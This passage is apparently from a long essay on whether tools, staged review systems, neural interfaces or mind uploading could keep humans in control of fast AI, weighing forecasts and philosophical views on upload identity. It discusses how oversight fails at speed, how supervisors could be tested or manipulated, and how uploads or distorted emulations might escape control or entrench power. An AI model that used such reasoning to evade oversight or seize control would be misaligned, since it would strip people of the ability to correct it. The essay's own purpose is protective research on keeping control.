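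The 50% applies only if emulation eventually arrives. In 20% of the scenarios, computers never became powerful enough, and counting those reduces the chance by 2064 to 40%. An earlier version of the paper used different computing data and gave an earlier halfway date of 2059, but 51% of its scenarios failed, so the overall chance by then was only about 25%. Both versions also assume that scientists will eventually learn to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg recommends taking the results with "a great deal of salt", since they depend on his guesses.

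The economist Robin Hanson, in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, objected that Sandberg's model has the cost of computing stop falling too early. Computing now looks like the smaller problem, although it was the last obstacle in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios. Schons thinks the main shortage is biological data. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) was closer to Schons's view, listing tiny probes for collecting data from neurons among the greatest uncertainties.

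In 2026, Schons forecast a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years is far more ambitious. A US government programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033. Unless Eon maps a whole mouse brain much sooner, it will have to guess most of the wiring.

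Schons's forecast for humans covers only a generic brain assembled from many people's data. Uploading someone would also require preserving that person's memories and personality, which he considers a further and more speculative step. The late 2040s would therefore be early for uploading anyone.

AI could speed up the work, but probably only once it was very powerful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that AI will match human abilities within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, well before anyone can emulate a person. Superintelligent AI could take over the tracing and modelling, but people or robots would still have to grow neurons, prepare tissue and test the process on mice. The post gives about six months as the shortest plausible time, and more than a year as a more realistic one. People would need another way to control the AI in the meantime.

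## Whether an uploaded person would still be a human in control

If engineers solve all these problems and upload someone accurately, the upload might be a human mind fast enough to supervise AI. Whether a human would still be in control depends on what the scan preserved of the person, and on who can copy, edit or switch off the upload.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) divides the question of whether a person would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer organized like a brain could be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how either neurons or computers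 could produce consciousness.

In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the old pieces did. The person's behaviour never changes, so they keep saying they are conscious. Their consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished suddenly, it would have to depend on one tiny component, since engineers could always replace a larger one in smaller steps. If it faded, the person might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that the person's consciousness would stay.

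The argument assumes perfect replacements, so it is much less reassuring about an early, approximate upload. Under that assumption, the upload would claim to be conscious whether or not it was, so asking it wouldn't settle the matter. Someone committed to a biological theory of consciousness can agree that it would be very strange for consciousness to fade and still think it would happen.

### Whether it would be the same person

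Uploading could destroy the brain during the scan, replace it gradually or leave it intact. For gradual uploading, Chalmers describes tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place. Nobody has such devices, and current research leads towards the destructive kind.

To argue that destructive uploading kills the person, Chalmers first supposes that a man called Dave is scanned without harm. The original, BioDave, is still sitting in his chair, and the upload, DigiDave, is running on a computer. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had destroyed BioDave, DigiDave would be exactly the same, so it is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn DigiDave into Dave.

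Some philosophers reply that a person survives as whatever continues them most closely, so Dave would survive as DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. Chalmers prefers a reply based on Derek Parfit's work, in which Dave survives as both, although he isn't strictly identical to either. That reply doesn't settle which of them owns Dave's house.

The argument for survival uses gradual replacement. If engineers replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, no single month's change would seem large enough to kill him, so the fully uploaded Dave at the end should still be Dave. If he survives replacement over 100 months, he should also survive it over a few hours, then a few seconds, and perhaps all at once.

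The strongest reply from those who think the person dies is to accept everything except the last step. During gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain, and Dave's mind continues throughout. A destructive scan has no intermediate stages, because the brain stops and a machine later starts from a record of it. Similarly, people often think that a ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one by one, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. This reply doesn't require anyone to believe that losing one neuron is fatal. Its weakness is that nobody can say how many intermediate stages are enough.

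Philosophers are divided over whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, and 31% that the person dies. The essay *Killed by bad philosophy* describes a future in which our grandchildren conclude that we died needlessly because we couldn't accept that we were physical machines. But someone can accept that we are physical machines and still think that destroying one and building another doesn't save the first. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He would happily choose gradual uploading if it were available.

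### Which control questions depend on the answer

Suppose Dave supervises the AI that runs a power grid, and he has a destructive upload so that he can keep up with it.

| Question | Does it depend on consciousness or identity? |
|---|---|
| Has Dave kept control of the AI? | Yes. If the scan killed him, somebody else now has his job |
| Is there anyone in charge who can enjoy or suffer the results? | Yes, on consciousness |
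| Do backups protect Dave from death? | Yes, on identity |
| Should the upload inherit Dave's property and vote? | Partly, though a legislature could grant them to a copy |
| Does the upload understand the AI's plans? | No. Testers can plant errors and see whether it catches them |
| Can it stop the AI in time? | No. Testers can run a drill |
| Can someone else edit or pause the upload? | No. That depends on the hardware and the law |

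The grid operator can therefore find out whether the upload is a good supervisor without answering any philosophical questions. But those questions matter to Dave when he decides whether to have the scan. They matter to society too, because replacing its people with uploads that experience nothing would be a terrible mistake, even if the uploads passed every practical test.

### What uploading would gain

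Speed is the obvious benefit of uploading, and the reason Buterin's argument extends to it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Hanson tries to work out what a society of brain emulations, or "ems", would be like. He expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed, with hardware costs roughly proportional to speed.

Ems could also save archive copies at least every five minutes of their own time, which at that speed is every 0.3 seconds of ours. These copies could restore Dave after an accident or undo an edit that went wrong.

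The ability to inspect an uploaded person may be the most useful gain for supervision. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that researchers could read everything happening inside an emulation, repeat a computation exactly and compare altered versions. They could show Dave a plan with a planted error, then return him to his saved state and try a different error, so that he never learned to expect the test. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests testing loyalty in a similar way, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software.

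Researchers could read every one of Dave's neurons and still not know what he wants, so the behavioural tests would probably be more informative at first. Those tests also involve repeatedly deceiving Dave and erasing what he learned, so he might reasonably refuse them.

### One ordinary day

At 1,000 times human speed, Dave lives through 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, in one ordinary day. If he makes 100 copies of himself, together they live about 270 years in that day. But each copy has only 2.7 years to learn anything, so this isn't the same as one person thinking for 270 years. The copies also start with the same blind spots, so 100 of them approving a plan is much weaker evidence that the plan is good than 100 different people approving it.

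Even so, biological people would struggle to supervise the copies. Uploading might let Dave control a fast AI while leaving other people almost unable to control him. The copies do 100,000 days of work each day, so if a reviewer can check ten days' work in one day, checking it all would take 10,000 reviewers. If an official takes 30 seconds to find the stop button, each copy has more than eight hours to act first. If a committee meets monthly, Dave experiences about 82 years between meetings.

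Elections have a related problem. *Ideas wanted*, a forum discussion opened on behalf of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected proposals for democracy among people who can copy themselves. The table applies some of these proposals, and one of Hanson's, to 100 uploaded copies of Dave in a town with 10,000 other voters.

| Voting rule | Votes for the 100 Daves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
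| One vote for each running mind | 100 | Dave can make more copies before the election |
| One vote for each mind after 18 years of its own experience | 100 | The wait takes less than a week |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 100,000 | Anyone who can buy enough hardware can outvote the town |
| Each person's vote divided among their copies | 1 | A copy that has become quite different still has only a hundredth of a vote |

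Dividing the vote looks best to me, at least for a town that wants to keep its current balance of power. One contributor points out that political outcomes would then change only when somebody changed their mind. But if the same rule applied to Dave's property and welfare payments, each copy might have too little to live on. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. Dividing votes would also require monitoring, to track how many copies of Dave exist.

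Whoever does the monitoring could become very powerful. Shulman argues that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one carefully tested emulation, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties changed. It could have as many copies as it has other residents. He says the government could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. Uploads could therefore let rulers do without people who might refuse an order, as Buterin fears AI would, even though every soldier would have a human mind.

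Shulman also expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. If copies willingly accept deletion after a short task, their group can always use a rested copy, and might get several times as much work from the same hardware. Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that keeping everyone's values the same has drawbacks, particularly when copies need to adapt to different jobs, and that contracts and property rights provide most of the same benefits. He expects organizations of emulations to be somewhat larger than ours, but sees no reason for them to cover the whole world.

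That is a good objection to Shulman's prediction about economies, but it is less reassuring about police. Hanson accepts that workers in one range of jobs may all be copies of the same highly trained em, and such a police force would be enough to keep one government in power. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put copies of themselves in trusted posts.

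Shulman also suggests a more hopeful use for copies, in which two countries that distrust each other could form a joint inspection team with copies of an emulation that each side trusts. The team would run inside open-source software, watch for treaty violations and send only short, public messages. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. This arrangement would use uploads to limit power, though both countries would need to trust the computers.

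### People who don't upload

Hanson expects biological humans to live comfortably "on the margins" of em society. They could no longer earn wages, but he thinks they could live off fast-growing investments. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) considers this a very bright future for them. He argues that the robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders.

Shareholders have power because courts and police enforce their rights. If fast uploads ran the courts, people's investments would be only as safe as the uploads wanted them to be. In another post for Econlib, Caplan says that humans would stay in charge of politics and business if AIs were psychologically like robots, but he is much gloomier about AIs that are psychologically human, as uploads are meant to be. People who own nothing when wages disappear would also have no investments to live on.

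Hanson suggests that the em economy could double every few weeks and that the em era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as more than a thousand years. A biological voter might miss most of the important decisions between two elections.

The uploads in charge might not represent many people either. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson predicts that most ems would descend from the few hundred people who are most productive as ems. Billions of running minds could therefore share the temperaments and blind spots of a few hundred people.

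The upload economy Hanson describes now looks less likely than it did in 2016, because he assumes that uploads arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human-level abilities. AI that matches people will probably come first, and employers would then have less reason to hire uploads. But even if nobody used uploads as cheap labour, their speed and the ease of copying them would cause the same trouble for elections and oversight.

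### Altered values

A brain scan could preserve Dave's memories better than his values. In his overview of intelligence amplification, Benson-Tilsen points out that the structures beneath the cortex matter especially for what people value, but vary more physically, so modelling them accurately would take much more research. Developers under pressure might get the planning and language right and approximate the rest. He adds that engineers would fill many gaps with whatever seemed to work, without the influences that shape values in a normal childhood.

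Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He notes that brains tolerate small disturbances, that psychologists and psychiatrists have experience recognizing antisocial tendencies, and that uploads would want to avoid becoming people they didn't want to be. These are advantages over an unfamiliar kind of AI, but they help most with changes large enough for someone to notice.

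The risk from later edits could add up. If each edit has a 1% chance of changing Dave's values without anyone noticing, and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 edits will do so. Shulman expects competition to push people towards edits that raise productivity at some risk to sanity or values, since those who refuse may no longer be able to afford the hardware they run on.

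Keeping an unedited Dave to compare with the new one would help. But the new Dave may like his new values and refuse to go back, and the old Dave may be too slow to understand the new one's reasons. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened gradually enough. He may well be right, but the person who survives can still end up wanting things the original would have fought to prevent.

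### Backups, theft and ownership

Buterin is clearly right that backups would protect people from accidents, provided that a restored copy counts as the same person. But Hanson expects most ems to fear the theft of their minds, which could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments.

Suppose each backup site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year and a 1% chance of being robbed, and that these events are all independent. With one site, Dave faces a 1% chance of each. With five, the chance of losing every backup falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that someone steals at least one rises to nearly 5%. Encryption would greatly reduce that risk, unless the thief also got the key. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt a mind to run it, so running copies would remain exposed.

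A thief who stole an exact copy of Dave would threaten his privacy and could also use the copy to practice manipulating him, a threat no human official has ever faced. The thief could try thousands of arguments, threats and fake emergencies on the copy, resetting it each time, until one persuaded it to release control of the power grid. Then the thief could use the same approach on the real Dave.

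Thieves would have commercial motives too. Shulman expects the incentive to pirate emulations to be stronger than for any software today, because labour would be a much larger part of business costs. Hanson replies that low wages for emulations would remove most of the profit from enslaving them. Low wages would not deter someone who steals a mind for its secrets or its authority.

The owner of the hardware could slow Dave down, pause him, or stop paying for his electricity, all without stealing anything. They could also control what he sees. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, for example as tests of their loyalty. An owner could put Dave in one without his agreement, so that he believed he had stopped the AI when he had only pressed a simulated button.

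Hanson doesn't expect temporary copies to resist being ended after their tasks, because he thinks they will see it as choosing not to remember a part of themselves. Reason's reviewer, in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, sees this as a huge potential source of conflict, but notes that copies that wanted to rebel would have only the energy and computing time their tasks required. Uploaded people who don't have a few spare minutes to think about their situation are hardly in control of it.

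Dave would be safer if he owned his hardware, or if two independent companies each ran a copy of him and compared what the copies saw. Neither company should be able to edit or pause him without the other's consent. Even then, he would depend on electricity, replacement parts and a government that enforced his rights. A biological person also depends on others, but nobody can remotely change how fast they think.

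### Partly successful emulations

Research on uploading could be dangerous long before anyone uploads a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for The Conversation, thinks a cruder method would probably come before an accurate one and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". He expects the research to lead even earlier to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular brain. He considers this path less safe than designing AI from mathematical principles, because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

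Eth compares three paths to human-level AI: building it from scratch, borrowing from the brain and emulating a particular person. He thinks brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous because it would be messier and harder to align than AI built from scratch, but would lack the compassion and other human values that an emulation might keep. His graph of safety against similarity to the brain dips in the middle and ends highest at emulation. The curve illustrates his judgement and is not based on data.

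The first of his paths, AI built without copying the brain, has turned out to be messy too, since today's leading models are large trained networks that their own developers only partly understand. This reduces the safety advantage that Bostrom and Eth gave this path over brain-inspired AI, but it doesn't make brain-inspired AI safe.

Eth would still prefer emulation to come before AI built from scratch. He reports Bostrom's objection that AI built from scratch will eventually be more powerful anyway, so developing emulations first would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that fast, intelligent and ethical uploads would handle the second transition better than we would. He admits that if markets determined who was uploaded, they would select for profitable workers, who might not be especially ethical. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe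 AGI*, says that emulation is not a stable resting point, but thinks it may help people build safe AI.

He also argues that a bad upload probably couldn't take over quickly, because none of the world's billions of existing human-level minds has done so. But an upload might be able to make thousands of loyal copies of itself or think for 2.7 years in a day, which none of those minds can do.

Benson-Tilsen warns that even a half-accurate emulation could be a major and extremely dangerous advance in AI, because someone could keep giving it more hardware, while a human brain is limited by the size of the skull. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex to usefully reorganize beyond a limited set of tweaks. If he is right, extra hardware would mostly allow faster emulations and more copies, but that would be enough to make an emulation with distorted values hard to stop.

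For a funder, a project's value depends largely on whether it advances accurate emulation faster than it advances brain-inspired AI. Eth recommends tiny probes that record the brain from inside, because emulation needs fine detail while brain-inspired AI needs general principles. But he also says such probes would benefit neuroscience as a whole, so they could help reveal those principles too. It would be a warning sign if a laboratory's discoveries kept improving ordinary AI models while its emulations still couldn't predict an animal's behavior. A funder could agree with the laboratory beforehand on which results to keep private and what would end the funding.

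## Choosing between the routes and putting them in order

The table compares the four routes as ways to keep humans in control of AI. "Measured" means somebody has observed the result, "estimated" means it comes from a calculation or forecast, and "guessed" means it comes mostly from judgement.

| | Better tools | Staged systems | Neural interfaces | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI (measured) | Five decisions add about 8% to a ten-year flood project (estimated) | The best users roughly match a mouse (measured) | 1,000 times a person's speed (guessed) |
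| Safety | Programmers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions (measured) | Testers refused only 14% of planted dangerous commands (measured) | An AI could influence its user directly (guessed) | The upload may not keep the person's values (guessed) |
| Feasibility | In everyday use (measured) | In use for programming (measured) | Works for some paralysed people (measured) | No convincing emulation of any animal (measured) |
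| Earliest useful date | Now (measured) | Now, for work that people can review as plans (estimated) | About 2040, if ever (guessed) | About 2050 (guessed) |
| Ease of undoing | Users can close the program, though some won't work without it (measured) | Easy until the people who know the old work leave (guessed) | Surgeons can remove the device but may not reverse its effects (estimated) | Impossible with today's scans, which destroy the brain (measured) |

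The date for neural interfaces assumes that the number of electrodes doubles every year until it reaches a million in 2036, and that trials and approval then take about four years. The date for uploading starts from Schons's optimistic forecast of a generic human emulation in the late 2040s and allows a little longer for copying a particular person.

Most of the cells for tools and staged systems contain measured results, and some of those results are poor. Uploading looks better on speed partly because nobody has yet tested whether an upload would approve a bad plan. The measurements for neural interfaces come from people moving cursors and typing, so they are weak evidence about whether an implant would help anyone supervise AI. Adding up the cells to score each route would therefore be misleading.

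### When AI might overtake human researchers

How much these dates matter depends on how soon AI becomes too capable for ordinary supervision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the automated coder. AI reaches it when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

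In August the AI Futures Project published a simple method for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at the leading company twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If each doubling takes eight months instead, the date moves to mid-2029. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible.

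In November the forecast dates moved much closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would choose automated researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

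Others close to the field have moved in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 or 2029, where AGI is roughly AI as capable as a person across most mental work. In December 2025 he thought it could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

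The November forecasts depend heavily on one report that outsiders can't fully check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says publishing the details could help others go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November, so either something surprising has happened or METR's estimate is too high.

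The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more conservative. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. The panel also used a demanding definition of AGI, which Lee (2026) describes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The AI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

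The different definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI could replace researchers at an AI company years before it met the panel's standard. The survey also closed in May 2026, almost six months before METR's report. I'd still give the panel less weight than the newer forecasts, because experts have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and forecasters who were accurate about 2026 may well not be accurate about 2035.

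### Three cases: 2028, 2035 and 2050

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends preparing for several plausible futures instead of planning around one date. In the three hypothetical cases here, AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2028, 2035 or 2050.

If it happens in 2028, a funder starting in December 2026 has between one and two years. Only tools and staged systems could be ready by then, and staged systems probably only for work that people already know how to review. The first participants in Neuralink's pivotal trial would not finish until about early 2029, and the American brain-mapping programme would have scanned, at best, a thirtieth of a mouse brain. The money should go to measuring whether reviewers catch errors, enforcing the boundaries between stages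 and gaining time.

By 2035, some people with ALS might have been using a commercial implant for several years. If electrode counts doubled every 2.6 years, as Neuralink's plan would imply, an implant would have about 19,000 electrodes, far short of a million. Researchers might have emulated a fly or a fish, and perhaps a mouse. Tools and staged systems would still be the only routes ready for general use, but people would have had eight years to practise with them. A city could have run its flood-defence system through several bad winters and learned which decision points were useless.

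In the 2050 case, ten doublings at the same pace would bring neural interfaces to about a million electrodes just in time, but the extra electrodes might not improve anyone's understanding. On an optimistic schedule, the first human emulation would be a year or two old and would probably be generic. It would be a poor choice to supervise anything important, because people would have had little time to test its memory or values.

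Tools and staged systems therefore come first in all three cases. The choice of forecast mainly affects how much money to spend on the other two routes. Suppose a funder gives the cases chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and thinks a neural interface has a one-in-four chance of improving control if researchers have until 2050. The chance that it helps in time is then a quarter of 20%, or 5%. That could still justify a modest grant, especially if few others are paying for the research, but neglecting the first two routes to fund it would be reckless.

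### What enhancing people is for

People who favour enhancement disagree about what it should achieve. The 2023 forum post *We have to Upgrade* argues that there is no good outcome unless humans become superintelligent themselves. It estimates that humans would lose control of AI in about 6 years, around 2029, but would need about 15 years of upgrading, until around 2038, to take part as equals.

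Some commenters thought even that was too hopeful. One saw essentially no chance of an upgrade within 15 years, because human testing could take that long even if researchers already had a version that worked on chimpanzees. Another, who had left a neuroscience PhD to work on AI, had come to think substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away.

Carl Shulman's reply to *We have to Upgrade* challenges its aim. He thinks the available enhancements would let people keep up with AI for no more than "a few weeks or months". AI research would keep improving the AI half of any human-AI partnership while the brain changed little, so the partnership would soon be effectively an AI system. In his view, enhancement has to be useful by improving early decisions, such as those involved in successfully aligning the first very capable AI.

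Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a model rewrite its own training code, and it refuses because an enhanced engineer notices a flaw in the safety case that everyone else missed. The refusal still matters three months later, even if the model is by then far smarter than she is. On this view, a funder should ask which decision an enhancement would improve and whether the enhancement would arrive in time.

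This raises a problem for the slower routes, since Shulman expects little from enhancement before AGI arrives. If the benefit lies in early decisions, an ordinary tool that helps people check a safety case in 2027 may help more than a much better implant in 2040. He mentions one unusual use for neural interfaces, letting American and Chinese leaders check whether the other is telling the truth about an AI treaty. Such a device could work without making anyone cleverer, but it would have to detect lies reliably in people with strong reasons to defeat it, and a false reading could wreck the treaty.

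Kitamura (2025) uses a mathematical model in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* to reach a similar conclusion about keeping pace. He assumes that a person truly consents to something only if their own brain does the thinking that makes the consent valid. The brain also has to process whatever passes between it and the machine, which limits how much they can exchange, however powerful the machine is. If AI improves exponentially, it eventually passes any fixed limit.

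As a remedy, he proposes adding brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In the model, they can grow without limit, though with an increasing risk of changing who the person is. This part of the argument assumes that the hardest engineering has already succeeded.

Bostrom has a different reason for enhancing people first, which is to have more competent people in charge of the transition to superintelligence. In The Conversation, he recommends genetic engineering together with institutional changes that would make society wiser. He thinks this would bring superintelligence sooner, because cleverer people would also make faster progress in computer science, and he doesn't expect it to help people keep up. He accepts that drawback for the sake of a better-managed transition.

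The value of this trade depends on what the cleverer people do. If enhancement helps them build AI twice as fast but makes them only slightly better at spotting danger, everyone is worse off. Bostrom doesn't measure either effect, and probably nobody could at present. His argument also seemed more practical when he could cite a survey giving human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The institutional half of it has held up better, since a government can create an independent inspectorate much faster than a child grows up.

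### Genetic enhancement

Genetic engineering is outside the four routes, but some people who have compared the options prefer it. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls germline engineering "the way that will work". This means producing a baby from a cell with many genetic variants associated with higher intelligence. He wants many people who are seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above average, a level that would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion. He thinks people that capable could solve the philosophical problems involved in building AI safely.

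Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12% of the differences between people's IQs. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that, or about a third. If scientists could raise a baby's score to 10 standard deviations above average, its expected IQ would be about 3.3 standard deviations above average, or 150. To reach Benson-Tilsen's goal with the same scores, they would have to raise the score by 21 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that a pattern found among ordinary people would hold for combinations of genes that no living person has.

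The main practical obstacle is that scientists don't yet fully know how to give an engineered cell the chemical marks that switch genes on and off as it needs to develop into a healthy baby. If they solved that problem and the first child was born in 2032, the child would be 18 in 2050 and probably wouldn't do original research until several years later. So genetic enhancement would come too late in all three cases, including the slowest, unless something delayed AI further. Benson-Tilsen thinks humanity probably does have time, but the newer forecasts make that hard to accept without a long slowdown. He also thinks delaying AI helps only if people have a way out to work towards.

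Editing adults' brain cells would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, since many genes have already had their effect by adulthood and the edits wouldn't reach every cell. Shulman also points out that much of the variation in people's abilities comes from early brain development. Two standard deviations would be an enormous gain for one person, but researchers first have to deliver the edits without damaging the cells' DNA.

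The ethical objections are at least as serious as the delay. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a baby can't consent to being engineered, and replies that parents could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity. That would be good for the child, but it isn't consent, and a child created to rescue humanity might find that expectation hard to refuse. The change could also pass to the child's descendants, which makes it more radical than most neural interfaces. Benson-Tilsen calls engineering babies the most politically contentious of his methods and thinks people could greatly reduce its risks. Parents and legislators would need much better evidence that the risks can be reduced this far before the first such baby is born.

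He is dismissive of the milder options. He counts search engines and text editors as support for thinking, but says they can't solve the basic problem that nobody can see or fully understand how people think. That may be true if the goal is to produce geniuses, but a tool that makes an ordinary official twice as likely to notice a fault in a contract doesn't need a theory of thought.

### How the routes depend on one another

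AI already helps researchers trace neurons, so progress in AI makes uploading cheaper. Shulman suggests using early AGI to try to emulate human brains. He thinks emulations could eventually go much further than other kinds of enhancement, because people could keep improving them.

If people need a very capable AI to create the first upload, they must already be able to control that AI, or at least trust it. Uploading could help them control later generations of AI, but they would have to supervise the first one by other means, most likely a staged system. Shulman also shares Bostrom's worry that research on uploading would produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an upload.

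Staged systems could also make neural interfaces safer. Suppose an AI proposes a new stimulation setting for a woman's implant. A separate program checks the proposal against her medical record, and her doctor reviews the expected effects. The woman then tries the setting for a day, with fixed hardware limits on the current. Afterwards the device automatically returns to the old setting and stays there unless she asks for the new one, so the new setting can't influence her decision. This would slow down improvements to the device, but the delay seems reasonable when the device can change what she wants.

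Slowing AI would help every route, especially the slower ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Agreeing was the easy part, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), published a few days later.

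By the end of November, Anthropic had voluntarily taken some concrete measures, which Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* along with proposed principles for legislation. The company had postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also begun a trial 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, to prevent a model from producing its own successor without human involvement.

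OpenAI responded a few hours later by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay.

The waiting periods resemble decision points for a whole company only if somebody can refuse to continue when the wait ends. They are also far shorter than the slower routes need. A company that works at twice its old pace but stops for six weeks a year still makes as much progress each year as it used to make in about 1.8 years. The plan in *We have to Upgrade* would need a delay of about nine years, or 78 six-week pauses. The commenter who had studied neuroscience thought people would need something like 20 years, and that the same effort would do more to delay the loss of control than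 to speed up enhancement research. If that is right, someone who wants neural interfaces or uploading to succeed should consider funding work on AI treaties and inspections first.

### A procedure for a funder

Sarma and colleagues advise organizations to choose observable triggers in advance for revising their plans. Their examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A funder could check for these every three months. If either happens, the funder should move money from work that needs decades to reviewers, tests and efforts to slow development. It can move some of the money back if governments agree on a long and enforceable slowdown. The funder also has to decide beforehand how to measure automation, because the share of work that Anthropic says Claude "leads" isn't necessarily the share Claude has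 substantially automated.

Within each route, the funder should begin with cheap experiments whose results could end the project. Comparing an existing implant with a good screen costs far less than developing a new implant, and a poor result could save most of the development money.

| Route | Result that justifies funding the next route | Result that should stop the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools | People catch errors and keep their unaided skills, but checking every step makes the work too slow | People accept nearly everything, or lose skills that practice doesn't restore |
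| Staged systems | Reviewers catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors and can stop the system, but lose important time conveying their decisions | Reviewers miss most errors and the organization refuses to slow the work |
| Neural interfaces | Users catch clearly more errors than they do with a good screen and can explain the plan with the device off, but think too slowly | Users do no better than with a screen, or stimulation changes their choices without their agreement |
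| Uploading | No further route, but success with one animal justifies trying a larger one | Discoveries keep improving ordinary AI while emulations still can't predict an animal's behaviour |

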